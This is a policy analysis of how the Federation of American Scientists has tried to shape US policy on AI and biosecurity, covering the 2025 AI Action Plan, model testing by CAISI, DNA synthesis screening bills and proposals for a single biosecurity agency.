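FAS often deals with officials in private, as it did at the Capitol Hill forum, so the public can follow only part of its work with the executive branch. Formal comments leave the fullest record because agencies that ask the public for advice usually publish the replies. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, keeps one such archive, *Comments Received in Response to*, for the 2025 AI Action Plan.

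FAS also posts many of its comments itself, and some are detailed enough for an agency to copy. Its *FAS Comment RE* opposes parts of a 2026 White House proposal on federal grants, but offers milder wording in case the budget office goes ahead. Comments on a proposed regulation have some legal force because a court can reject the rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, but officials can disregard every comment on a policy plan.

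Memos and letters show who wrote them, when, and which office should act, but not whether anyone in that office read them. In early 2025, the Federation of American Scientists asked the budget office in a letter to keep its detailed guidance on the lists that agencies publish of their uses of AI.

Private briefings leave almost no record unless a participant mentions them. FAS counted six briefings to policymakers during its project on AI and global risk, but the count does not show what policymakers took from them. When someone from FAS joins the government, the public learns only their name and job title. Ali Nouri left the FAS presidency to join the Biden administration in 2021, and FAS places other experts in temporary federal jobs. People in these posts can argue for a proposal in meetings that outsiders never hear about, but their appointments alone are not evidence that they did so.

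### What FAS asked for in 2025

In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan that would maintain American dominance in the field. The following month OSTP asked the public for ideas by 15 March, according to the Federal Register (2025). FAS responded, and OSTP received more than 10,000 comments in all, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025).

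The Federation of American Scientists sent 22 recommendations, many of them from earlier Day One memos. Most were about other subjects, such as visas, teachers and government purchasing. Four had a direct bearing on biological risk:

- The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security would test AI research tools for dangerous biological capabilities.
- Developers could confidentially report newly discovered dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, to a federal early warning system.
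- A voluntary hub would collect reports of AI incidents, including possible misuse involving biological weapons.
- The administration would support NIST's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, which tested models and worked with industry on standards.

FAS also wanted legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models in good faith. More than 350 researchers had requested this protection in 2024. It could make it easier for people outside AI companies to check biological safeguards.

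The first proposal adapted Moulange and Rose's 2023 memo for a new administration. They had written the memo to meet a requirement in President Biden's executive order, which was no longer in force. FAS now presented the same programme as a way to "stay ahead of potential adversaries" and build on Homeland Security's earlier work. It kept the Energy Department's test facility and the link to intelligence assessments, but replaced the memo's cost estimates with a general request for sustained funding. The change of emphasis was sensible, since the new administration had little interest in finishing work its predecessor had ordered.

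FAS was less careful about biological risks in its proposals to speed up science. It asked for large shared datasets to train AI models in the life sciences, and for self-driving laboratories to discover new materials. Its summaries of these ideas did not cover controls on hazardous pathogen data or safeguards for automated laboratories, although FAS had asked for proposals on both in the 2023 sprint.

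A bigger omission was that FAS's comment made no request about DNA synthesis, even though Rath had written an FAS memo on the subject. The screening condition on federally funded purchases was due to start on 26 April, six weeks after the comment deadline, and the new administration had not committed to it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the White House to preserve and reaffirm the screening framework, and NTI asked it to strengthen the framework.

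### How the July plan compared

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. According to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the first biosecurity provisions would require all institutions with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and the government would create ways to enforce this. OSTP would also bring suppliers and officials together so that suppliers could share information about suspicious customers. This would close a gap that lets a buyer turned away by one company try another.

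| Subject | FAS's comment | The July 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Biological testing | A joint programme at Energy and Homeland Security | CAISI evaluates advanced models for national security risks |
| Early warning | A system for developers' reports of dangerous capabilities | No equivalent system |
| Incident reporting | A voluntary national hub | Sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities, but no general hub |
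| The AI Safety Institute | Continued support | A prominent role for its successor, CAISI |
| DNA synthesis | No request | Enforceable screening and shared information about customers |

The plan's most specific biosecurity measures therefore concerned the one subject in the table that FAS had left out. On testing, the plan was closer to the Johns Hopkins comment, which had asked the AI Safety Institute to develop the biological tests. Giving the testing to CAISI made use of its existing agreements with developers, but those agreements cover general-purpose models, and FAS had also asked for tests of specialised research tools.

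The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published its assessment the week after the plan appeared. It called the recommendations on biosecurity and cybersecurity "prudent" and welcomed CAISI's role. It claimed a closer resemblance to its own work on other subjects, saying that the plan's ideas on scientific datasets and materials discovery echoed Day One proposals and that a toolbox for buying AI closely matched its recommendation. FAS offered its memos on early warning, incident reporting and CAISI to help carry out the plan, but did not claim that the White House had adopted them.

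FAS's main criticism was that the plan lacked money, adequate staff and clear timelines, and that the administration was making deep cuts to the agencies that would have to carry it out. FAS also objected to the removal of references to diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk.

The other major disagreement was over state laws. The plan would keep federal AI money from states with "burdensome" AI regulations but let them pass "prudent" ones, according to ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). FAS thought these terms were so unclear that officials could use them to block almost any rule they disliked. It wanted states to remain free to experiment while there was no national standard. State laws also matter for biological risk because a state could require developers to test their models before Congress did.

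### A year later

FAS's warning about money and staff has proved fairly accurate. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed the status of the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. The administration had produced a completed public output for seven, partly carried out 54, and was still working on nine. Public information was not enough to verify the other 33. Agencies made the most progress where they only had to issue a document, and less where they needed money from Congress or cooperation from others.

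Biosecurity was one of the areas with less evidence. The Wilson Center found neither the stronger screening rules nor the arrangement for suppliers to share information about customers, though it acknowledged that some work might be secret. In July, the Congressional Research Service (2026) also could not determine whether officials had replaced the 2024 screening framework. Both reviews predate the White House's screening policy of 5 November 2026.

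The Wilson Center listed CAISI's published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and its preliminary study with Britain's AI Security Institute of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. However, there was no public evidence of how agencies used the results, and evaluations protect people only if the officials who receive them know how to respond.

The administration also went further than the plan in opposing state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 set up a process for identifying laws to challenge, and the Justice Department created a task force to sue over them.

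The National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of programmable cloud laboratories, including $380 million of its own money. If any of the laboratories handle biological material, the foundation could require the customer checks that Alexanian proposed in 2023. This would be much easier while writing the grants than after the laboratories had opened.

### Early warnings and incident reports

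FAS published the original early warning and incident reporting memos, both addressed to Congress, in June 2024 during its sprint on AI legislation. In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee wanted to give defenders as much time as possible before knowledge of a dangerous capability became public. Kraprayoon and O'Brien later joined FAS's 2025 AI safety fellowship.

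One proposal was a clearinghouse at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Developers of advanced models would have to report the results of tests for dual-use capabilities. The bureau would sort the reports by urgency and pass them to the right people. Other agencies would lead working groups of officials, companies and outside experts to reduce the dangers reported. The system would also share information about capabilities that could help defenders.

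If a company found that its unreleased model could diagnose failed attempts to make a virus, which earlier models could not do, it would report this to the bureau. The bureau might then alert the health and homeland security departments, which could ask DNA suppliers to look more closely at certain orders before the company released the model. Without such a system, the suppliers might learn about the capability at the same time as an attacker.

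The main weakness for biology is that the bureau specialises in trade, so it would depend on other agencies to judge how serious a report was. A duty on developers of "advanced" models might not cover a small academic design tool. The clearinghouse would also hold a list of dangerous capabilities that hostile governments would want to see.

FAS's 2025 comment weakened the proposal by making reporting voluntary and leaving the choice of agency open. The White House could have started this version without waiting for Congress, but the companies most reluctant to report would have been free to stay out.

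The incident reporting hub would deal with problems that arose after people began using an AI system. In its 2024 memo, the Federation of American Scientists modeled the hub on public reporting schemes in cybersecurity, and its 2025 comment added aviation and medical regulators as models. Reports would be confidential, and NIST was one possible host.

A biological case might involve a customer who repeatedly gets around a model's safeguards. One company can close that person's account, but it cannot easily tell whether they are doing the same elsewhere. A hub could warn other developers or reveal a weakness that several models share. It would need clear rules about which users' details companies could pass on, especially since many of those users would be legitimate scientists. Reports to a voluntary hub would also be a poor measure of how common misuse was, because a rise might only mean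 that more companies had joined.

### CAISI and NIST

FAS's third idea was to give CAISI a larger role in making AI reliable and secure. This was probably the aim of the 2025 fellowship memo on a national centre for that purpose. CAISI suits the role because it already tests models for biological risks and works with the leading developers. The obstacle is its budget, which FAS described in October 2026 as very limited. FAS also reported that efforts to increase the budget had not succeeded, and doubted that CAISI had enough staff to evaluate many models within 30 days.

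In 2024, CAISI's predecessor drafted guidance, NIST AI 800-1, on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. FAS praised the draft's thorough documentation and its advice to leave a margin of safety, but asked for three main changes.

First, developers should measure both the total risk and how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. They should also consider what the model could do with access to other software or equipment, such as when a language model can operate biological design tools. FAS cited OpenAI's biological study to warn that even careful measurement does not show how much risk is too much.

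FAS also wanted firmer language on stopping development. In one passage of the draft, companies were to "adjust" their plans if risks became unacceptable, while in another they were to "adjust or halt". FAS wanted "adjust or halt" throughout, with criteria for deciding when a risk was unmanageable. Finally, it asked for repeated safety tests during development and for release in stages. FAS acknowledged in its comment that voluntary guidance could not replace regulation.

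Later that year, NIST made a more directly relevant request, for advice on AI models for chemistry and biology (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information*). Several research groups replied, including Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Batalis and Venkatram 2024, *RFI Response*). FAS's collection of public comments contains no reply, but FAS may still have replied, because the collection also omits a response that FAS says it sent NIST earlier in 2024. If it didn't, it missed a good opportunity to present the Bio x AI memos, two of which proposed tests or reviews of these models.

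### Executive Order 14409

By 2026 the White House was paying more attention to dangerous AI capabilities, but mainly to hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

A White House order gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can give the government early access to a "covered frontier model" and work with officials to choose trusted partners, who receive it before the public. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

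It also told the Treasury Department to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find and check the flaws and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse partly resembles the FAS early warning system, but it tracks software flaws, whereas Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted to track what AI models could do.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House announced the framework was ready by the August deadline but refused to say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and said the choice of models was among the things outsiders did not know.

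Mingyan (Iris) Liu wrote FAS's memo on the order, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which appeared on 9 October. Liu's main objection was that the National Security Agency (NSA) helps to set the tests and its director then decides which models meet the threshold, so no outsider would catch a mistake. The government could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, and developers might see little reason to take part in tests they could not examine.

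Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department would assign each evaluation to a federally funded research centre, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centre would test the model on an isolated system and report whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short or gave an unclear result. The NSA's director would still make the decision. Liu estimated that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 38 to 58 staff-years of work, less than 1% of the Defense Department's current limit on such work.

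Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, at a cost of about $2.5 million. Applicants would have to show a public need for early access, protect the model and keep records of its use. Without published criteria, officials might favour companies they already knew. An earlier federal partnership on cybersecurity never published its criteria, and its first members were mostly large technology and security firms. Developers who offer managed access to biological models face the same problem and could use similar criteria.

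The memo does not propose extending the tests to biology, and it names centres chosen for their work on computing and cybersecurity. There also appears to be no biological equivalent elsewhere. CAISI's voluntary agreements include biosecurity tests, but no public order sets a biological threshold above which a model would receive special treatment. The interagency group under the July 2026 research policy has no power over models. Responsibility for nuclear risk is clearer, since the National Nuclear Security Administration leads some of the government's tests of AI models on that subject.

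Officials could not simply add biology to the existing order, because the order gives the government no more than 30 days with a model. Evaluators can test hacking on an isolated computer network, but a laboratory trial like the one in Cambridge takes longer than that.

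## Advice to Congress and the case for a single biosecurity agency

White House policy has little power over a DNA supplier whose customers take no federal money, and a later president can cancel the policy. Fixing either problem requires a law. Much of FAS's advice to Congress on AI and biology has gone through the NSCEB, the biotechnology commission that Congress created in its defence bill for 2022. According to slides from NSCEB, four of the 11 commissioners are members of Congress, including the chair, Senator Todd Young of Indiana. They can introduce the commission's recommendations as bills.

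FAS already had connections to other commissioners. Eric Schmidt's philanthropy backed the Day One Project, and Alexander Titus wrote an FAS memo on biomanufacturing. Such connections help FAS get its ideas considered, but they also make its influence harder to judge. If a recommendation resembles Titus's memo, for example, the idea may have come from Titus as a commissioner rather than from FAS.

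### The joint response of 2024

In January 2024 the commission published a list of policy options on AI and biotechnology. FAS replied on 9 April together with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, accepted nearly all of the options but wanted the commission to say which dangers mattered most. They named two: AI might make it easier to bring back viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, or to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. Rules aimed at these dangers would not affect the vast majority of work on AI and biology.

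| The commission's option | What the response changed |
|---|---|
| A consortium of government, industry and universities | It should first share information about the most severe risks |
| A comparison of American progress with that of rivals | Competition should not decide how strict oversight is |
| An independent group to assess risks | The government should settle the group's duties before creating it |
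| Standards for publishing potentially harmful algorithms | Officials should review the work before anyone funds or starts it |
| A national network of cloud labs | Security rules should come first, or at the same time |
| Standardised biological data | Data that could raise the risk of a pandemic need controls |
| More computing power for researchers | Users should have to meet safety and security conditions |
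| A working group with close allies | A wider international forum is also needed |

The biggest change concerned publication. Hopkins and colleagues wanted officials to catch risky projects at the start because, by the time scientists submit a paper, they have usually shared the work with collaborators and stored it on many devices, often without much security. Journals have also told the government that they do not want to decide what is too dangerous to print. Oliver Crook's university committees would also have begun their reviews at the start of a project.

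For cloud labs, the response recommended checks on customers, verification of the samples they send in, and logs of who ran which experiments. Tessa Alexanian's FAS memo had proposed similar checks four months earlier. The response also raised the concern that an automated laboratory could run thousands of experiments on how viruses spread or escape immunity, and that someone could use the results to train a dangerous model.

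Hopkins and colleagues also made proposals that were not among the commission's options. Developers of models with significant dual-use risks would have to test them, and an agency would audit the tests. The agency would then tell Congress what powers it needed to act on a bad result, because it was unclear whether any part of the government could do so. All DNA suppliers would have to screen orders and customers, and all buyers would have to use suppliers that screened. They also proposed limiting access to the riskiest design tools, training people who test AI models for biological threats, and granting more green cards to scientists with doctorates.

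The response is better evidence of FAS's positions than of its original ideas. The corresponding author, Melissa Hopkins, worked at Johns Hopkins, another of the four co-authors directed the centre there, and many of the footnotes cite the centre's own testimony and comments. The commission was also already considering DNA synthesis screening. Its interim report had promised to look at ways to put screening into law or formal rules, and the commission published a paper on the subject the same month.

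### The commission's final report

The commission published its final report on 8 April 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, it warned that China was rising quickly and that the United States was falling behind in areas including strategy, funding and talent. NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) set out an action plan that made 49 recommendations and proposed investing $15 billion. Most of the plan concerned growth and competition, but in recommendation 4.4a the commission asked Congress to direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" biotechnology and called for a government body to do this.

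FAS backed the whole report two days later. In its *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025), it predicted benefits for competitiveness, the supply chain and jobs. The recommendations it was most excited about included a national coordination office, help for companies trying to expand, research centres and training for workers, but not 4.4a or the recommendations on biological data and cloud labs. FAS's Yong-Bee Lim mentioned reducing the risks of misuse, but in April 2025 FAS seemed keener on building the industry than on reforming its oversight.

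Later that year FAS reviewed the report in more detail and matched its own memos to the recommendations in a table. The commentary praised the plan but criticised its adversarial approach to China, which might rule out useful scientific cooperation, and its limited attention to farming. It highlighted five memos on the report's section on data, research and biosecurity. None came from the Bio x AI sprint, although FAS had designed it to influence the commission.

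FAS still had questions about cloud labs and oversight, which it put to outside experts through its open call. It asked how the government could build on existing cloud labs and what data they should produce, but not how to keep dangerous customers out. It also asked what the new body in recommendation 4.4a should look like and how it would work. FAS thought the commission's claim that past biosafety and biosecurity efforts had "failed" needed "more nuanced analysis".

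### AI-ready data and Senate bill S. 4069

In an FAS memo on biological data, Erika DeBenedictis, Ben Andrew and Pete Kelly had proposed that the government pay for collaborative projects to produce "AI-ready" datasets, meaning data in a form that developers can use to train models.

Senators Young and Ben Ray Luján introduced a bill on the same subject in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) would give NIST two years to define "AI-ready" and write standards. Agencies would then require the biological data from certain federally funded research to meet those standards. Grant size, dataset size and the researchers' expertise would help determine which projects qualified. NIST would also have to make sure agencies gave researchers enough money to comply, and would set up a public database where agencies could publish the results.

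The memo by DeBenedictis and her co-authors called for new projects to create data, whereas the bill would mainly make data from research that agencies already fund easier to use. Good standards would help those projects but would not determine which missing data are worth collecting. Young's position as chair of the commission explains the bill's resemblance to the memo more simply than FAS's influence does. NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), a summary of the bill, traces it to the commission's own assessment of April 2025.

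On safety, the bill is weaker than the advice FAS co-signed in 2024. It requires cybersecurity frameworks, but its provisions on standards and publication set no separate rules for hazardous pathogen data. NIST's director could declare a dataset not AI-ready even if it met the definition, and might use that power to hold back dangerous data, but those provisions do not require it. Congress could fix this by adding something like the five levels of control that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed.

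Other bills would carry out related recommendations. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* lists a bill to create a national network of cloud labs and another to sequence the genomes of organisms on public lands.

### Evans's diagnosis

In June 2026, FAS published its own answer on oversight, *Transforming American Biosecurity*. The main person behind it was Sam Weiss Evans, who had led the commission's biosecurity team. The paper calls the current system "structurally incapable" of dealing with certain threats, and cites the commission's unanimous view that the problem is structural. This judgement is much harsher than the one FAS made in 2025, and Evans's move from the commission probably explains part of the change. Because Evans worked on both the commission and the paper, the commission's view is not fully independent evidence for the paper's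 conclusions.

The first of Evans's two main complaints is that the government makes rules in a "whoops then fix" cycle. Something goes wrong, officials reach for the nearest solution, and they give the job to whichever agency is convenient. Repeating this has scattered responsibility across dozens of agencies, and few people check whether the fixes work. An earlier article, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026), gives the example of the rules that followed the anthrax letters and a series of controversial experiments. The government rarely evaluated those rules, and some would not have prevented the incidents that led to them.

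Evans calls the second problem the "streetlight effect", after the habit of searching where the light is best. Each agency notices only the dangers that its existing tools can handle:

- NIH's biosafety guidelines bind institutions that take federal money, so privately funded research is largely outside their scope.
- The Federal Select Agent Program controls a short list of pathogens and toxins, which encourages other scientists to think that security is not their concern.
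- The Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict exports, so it tends to overlook risks that export controls cannot reduce.
- American work to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention looks for states that intend to make weapons, and leaves out civilian dual-use research.

The streetlight effect explains the gaps around AI better than the cycle of accidents does, because no AI-designed pathogen has yet caused a disaster for the government to react to. A design tool is not a listed pathogen, and its developer may not receive federal grants, so none of these programmes has an obvious reason to examine it.

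### Seven requirements for a new institution

The Federation of American Scientists paper does not say where in the government a new body should sit. It sets out what any such body would have to do:

1. Identify a danger before choosing a tool to deal with it, and keep the two decisions separate.
2. Judge risks with people from several sectors, so that no single industry or profession decides what counts as a threat.
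3. Cover research from its early stages to its use in products, whoever pays for it, including cloud labs and AI-enabled design.
4. Create new kinds of rules and technical safeguards when the existing ones do not work.
5. Test those rules before applying them to everyone, in anything from a small pilot to a formal "regulatory sandbox", where participants have legal protection while they try out a rule.
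6. Stay responsible for a policy until agencies have carried it out, and check that it works.
7. Revise the rules regularly, as software developers release new versions of a program.

Evans believes that a body that met only some of these requirements would leave particular weaknesses in place. Meeting all of them would be difficult, and some conflict with each other. Consulting many sectors and testing rules before using them take time, but Evans's main complaint is that the government is slow. The fourth requirement may be the hardest to get through Congress, because legislators would have to let an agency devise forms of regulation they cannot foresee. The paper gives no budget or staffing estimate, so Congress cannot use it to judge whether a new agency would be better value than more money for the existing ones.

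### Could screening have come in 18 months?

Evans's most specific claim is that an agency built on these principles would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months. Evans gives no starting date, but the history by Epstein and colleagues allows a rough test of the claim.

In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening all orders for synthetic DNA against known dangerous agents, with a clearinghouse to investigate matches. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended compulsory common standards and wanted federally funded researchers to use only suppliers that complied. If the government had taken 18 months to carry out that recommendation, screening would have started in mid-2008. Instead, officials set up a working group in June 2007, which did not publish draft guidance until November 2009.

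Some of that delay had little to do with how many agencies were involved. The advisory board reported that scientists disagreed about which sequences were dangerous and how best to check orders for them. Officials also chose voluntary guidance deliberately. They thought it would be easier to update than a law, and it did not require them to build a regulatory system. A single agency could have made the same choice, and it would have needed Congress to give it power over private suppliers.

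Industry worked at about the speed Evans has in mind. A group founded by five German companies held its first workshop on the subject in April 2008 and finished a code of conduct 19 months later, in November 2009. But the code was voluntary, and many companies already did much of what it described. In the summer of 2009, two large manufacturers had promoted a cheaper, automated method that used no human experts and compared orders with a preselected list they would keep updating. Critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did, and its backers gave it up by September, but a regulator in a hurry might have adopted it.

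Hasty legislation had caused trouble before. In 2004 Congress made it a serious crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, but it defined the virus so broadly that the law arguably also covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine. The advisory board later asked Congress to repeal the law. Evans would reply that testing and regular revision are meant to catch this kind of mistake.

The closest thing to a real test of the claim came later, with the 2024 framework's rule on federally funded purchases. The rule was due to start just under 18 months after President Biden ordered it. The existing agencies had almost met Evans's timetable when a new president made them start over. Writing the replacement took another 18 months.

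An 18-month timeline is realistic for a condition on federal funding, provided the science is ready and the White House wants the policy. That timeline is much less convincing for 2006, or for a rule covering private buyers. The best evidence for a dedicated agency is the 13 years between the first guidance and its revision in 2023. During those years the government had a policy, but no office had a strong enough duty to keep it up to date.

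### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would address both screening and the structure of the government. According to Ishan Mehta and Hopkins, it was the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States.

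Suppliers would have to check every order against a government list of dangerous sequences and verify each customer's identity. They would also submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system, without exposing customers' private data. This would help catch someone who splits a dangerous sequence into harmless-looking pieces and buys each from a different company. Anyone could suggest additions to the list, and the department could quickly add a new threat provisionally.

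To limit the burden, the department would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let suppliers process orders from established universities faster. It would review the rules at least every two years, twice as often as the White House policy of November 2026 requires.

Government auditors would test suppliers at random, including with fake attempts to buy dangerous material. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem. The Justice Department could sue violators for up to $500,000 if they are individuals or $750,000 if they are companies. A penalty that might ruin a small supplier would have little effect on a large one. The European Union's proposed law would instead allow penalties of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

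NIST would evaluate screening methods and the sequences proposed for the list. It would also develop prototype models that predict what a sequence does, which could help with AI-designed sequences unlike any on the list. Within a year it would open a "governance sandbox" to test biosecurity tools and ways of regulating biotechnology, much as Evans's fifth requirement suggests. The bill never mentions artificial intelligence and puts no duties on AI developers, though its supporters often present it as a response to AI.

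### The 90-day review

Section 6 of the U.S. Senate bill would give OSTP 90 days to list every federal power and programme in biosafety and biosecurity, judge whether each works, talk to industry and universities, find the gaps, and write a plan for improvement. OSTP would report to Congress within another 90 days and start carrying out the parts of the plan that need no new law.

The bill would require OSTP to evaluate "how consolidation" of rules and powers "should be implemented", which assumes that some consolidation is a good idea. OSTP would then report which powers, if any, belong in a common body and whether this would require creating a new one.

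The timetable is awkward because OSTP would have to consider which regulatory ideas from NIST's sandbox to include in the plan, which might be due months before the sandbox opens. Another agency could also take over the screening rules soon after they took effect, because the review covers them too. Suppliers might spend the first year preparing for regulation by the Commerce Department and then have to deal with another regulator.

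It is also unclear how the bill would fit with the November 2026 policy, which the White House issued after the senators wrote the bill. The bill would replace earlier federal guidelines only if they were voluntary. The November policy is compulsory for researchers with federal funding but optional for suppliers, who choose whether to qualify. Congress should say whether the policy stays in force, or suppliers may have to follow two lists of dangerous sequences.

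### Who supports the bill

FAS welcomed the bill on 6 February but focused almost entirely on section 6. Evans and colleagues called 90 days "ambitious" for a review involving so many agencies but thought the urgency was justified. They expected the review to lead to executive action, new laws and perhaps a "central oversight hub". They wanted to prepare bipartisan options before the bill passed, so that the administration would have a plan ready instead of "another study that gathers dust". *Transforming American Biosecurity*, which followed in June, was part of that preparation.

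Other supporters cared more about screening. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) said the bill would establish practical standards that many leading American companies already met. According to Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill because AI might make dangerous sequences easier to design and obtain. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton also listed NSCEB, EBRC and four companies as supporters: Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies, Ginkgo Bioworks and Aclid. Aclid sells screening services, so a screening requirement would bring it customers.

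### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee in January. Members of the House introduced a bipartisan bill on synthesis security, H.R. 10197, on 31 August, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law by mid-November, and neither appeared to have left committee by early December. If this Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce them.

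NTI was already looking to the next Congress, and asked the sponsors and committee leaders to combine the two bills and aim to pass the result early in 2027. It also wanted the law to cover sales to foreign customers. The Senate bill defines suppliers by their sales to people in the United States, so it would not cover an American company that sold only abroad.

A narrower U.S. House bill, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), got further. The bill, from Andrea Salinas and Richard McCormick, would amend an existing research law to support screening. House leaders listed a revised text for the floor in the week of 20 July. Better standards would make a later screening requirement easier to enforce, but they would not themselves require suppliers to screen.

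Bipartisan support may not be enough. Mehta and Hopkins pointed out that Congress was passing fewer bills than ever, and that disputes between parties and committees could stop even popular ones. They also noted that screening bills in New York and California might impose requirements sooner but could leave suppliers with different rules in each state. NSCEB, whose job includes helping Congress act on its recommendations, was due to close in late 2026. FAS and other outside groups will then have to do more of that work.

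### Should one agency be in charge?

The best argument for consolidation is that it would make one agency responsible. The November 2026 policy splits DNA screening among NIST, the health department, the FBI and the agencies that award grants, and none of them is responsible for noticing when a customer whom DNA suppliers have turned away starts using a cloud lab. A single agency could track such problems across businesses, and the White House would know which agency to contact.

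A single agency could also revise its rules without first getting a dozen others to agree, and it could be more independent than some current bodies. NIH, for example, has funded biological research while writing safety rules for it, so it has had reason to avoid rules that would slow its own grantees.

Opponents of a merger can argue that moving people and powers would be disruptive. Agencies will spend much of 2027 implementing the new screening policy, and reorganising at the same time would distract the officials doing this work. Some specialists might also leave rather than move. The health and agriculture departments draw up the lists of regulated pathogens because they have experts on human, animal and plant diseases, and those experts benefit from working near colleagues who study outbreaks.

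The regulatory capture that Mehta and Hopkins warned of is a risk under either arrangement. A single agency would give large companies one place to lobby, but if agencies stay scattered, a small office with few experts may depend on industry even more. Evans's second requirement, to involve several sectors, would help only if members from outside industry had enough time and money to participate fully.

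The atomic scientists who formed FAS campaigned in 1945 and 1946 for the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said the two jobs conflicted, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and split the jobs between separate agencies. Evans and colleagues want biosecurity institutions to align innovation, economic growth and security. If Congress gave a new agency all three aims, the agency could face the same conflict.

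With a single agency, one failure could also disrupt all biosecurity work at once. Staff and budget cuts at the health department stalled important biosecurity work, according to Mehta and Hopkins, while NIST was still developing its screening benchmarks. If both had belonged to the same agency, the cuts could have stopped both. In 2025, FAS raised a similar concern about the commission's proposed coordination office, warning that a director appointed by the president could lead to politicisation and sudden changes of strategy. A regulator with legal powers would be a more tempting target for political interference.

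Much of this disagreement is about why the government has been slow. A new agency should help a great deal if the main cause is that nobody is in charge, but it could be just as neglected if the main cause is that presidents and legislators have had other priorities. The history of screening supports both explanations. The guidance went unrevised for 13 years, but the same scattered agencies moved quickly once a president gave them a deadline.

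Congress could get many of the benefits of a single agency with a smaller change. It could give one office the legal duty to write and revise the rules on DNA synthesis, high-risk research and automated laboratories, for both private and federally funded work, and leave the disease specialists where they are. The office would need its own budget and the power to overrule other agencies on these subjects, or people could ignore it. CAISI could continue to test AI models and send any biological results to the office.

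Even a full merger would cover only part of biosecurity. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from a Harvard group, has one chapter on prevention and others on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding to them and recovering. Hospitals, intelligence agencies and vaccine makers would still have to do much of that work, whichever agency wrote the rules for laboratories.

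## How far federal decisions can be traced to the Federation

By late 2026 the federal government had acted on several subjects that FAS had written about, including DNA orders, tests of AI models and high-risk research, but this alone does not show that FAS had much to do with those actions. FAS's broadest claim of influence covers all the subjects of its Day One Project, which claims on its website to have inspired "over $2.6 billion in federal investment", eight new federal initiatives and four executive actions.

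FAS does not list these successes on the page or explain how it counted them. Day One Project's *Changing Policy*, an earlier version of the page, gives the same totals as later versions, although it counts from 2020 and they count from 2019. The totals still had not changed after FAS published its Day One 2025 memos, so the count is probably several years old.

Most of the $2.6 billion may have gone to one agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research. In March 2024 Correa named it as a Day One success, citing a memo by Geoffrey Ling and Michael Stebbins, and put its funding at over $2.5 billion. Congress gave the agency $1 billion for fiscal year 2022 and $1.5 billion for each of the next three years, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI). The first two years total $2.5 billion. If FAS counted that money,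 everything else the project inspired accounted for only about $100 million. The $2.6 billion total would also be out of date, because ARPA-H had received $5.5 billion by 2025.

The FAS memo may well have helped officials design the agency, but it did not give Joe Biden the idea. He was already promoting it on the campaign trail in August 2019, months before the Day One Project's public launch. A foundation had campaigned for the agency with support from Ling and Stebbins, who then wrote up the idea in more detail for FAS. FAS's *Day One Project Contributor Dr. Geoffrey Ling Will Testify Before Congress* states that Ling "first called for" the agency in the memo, but he had already supported the foundation's campaign.

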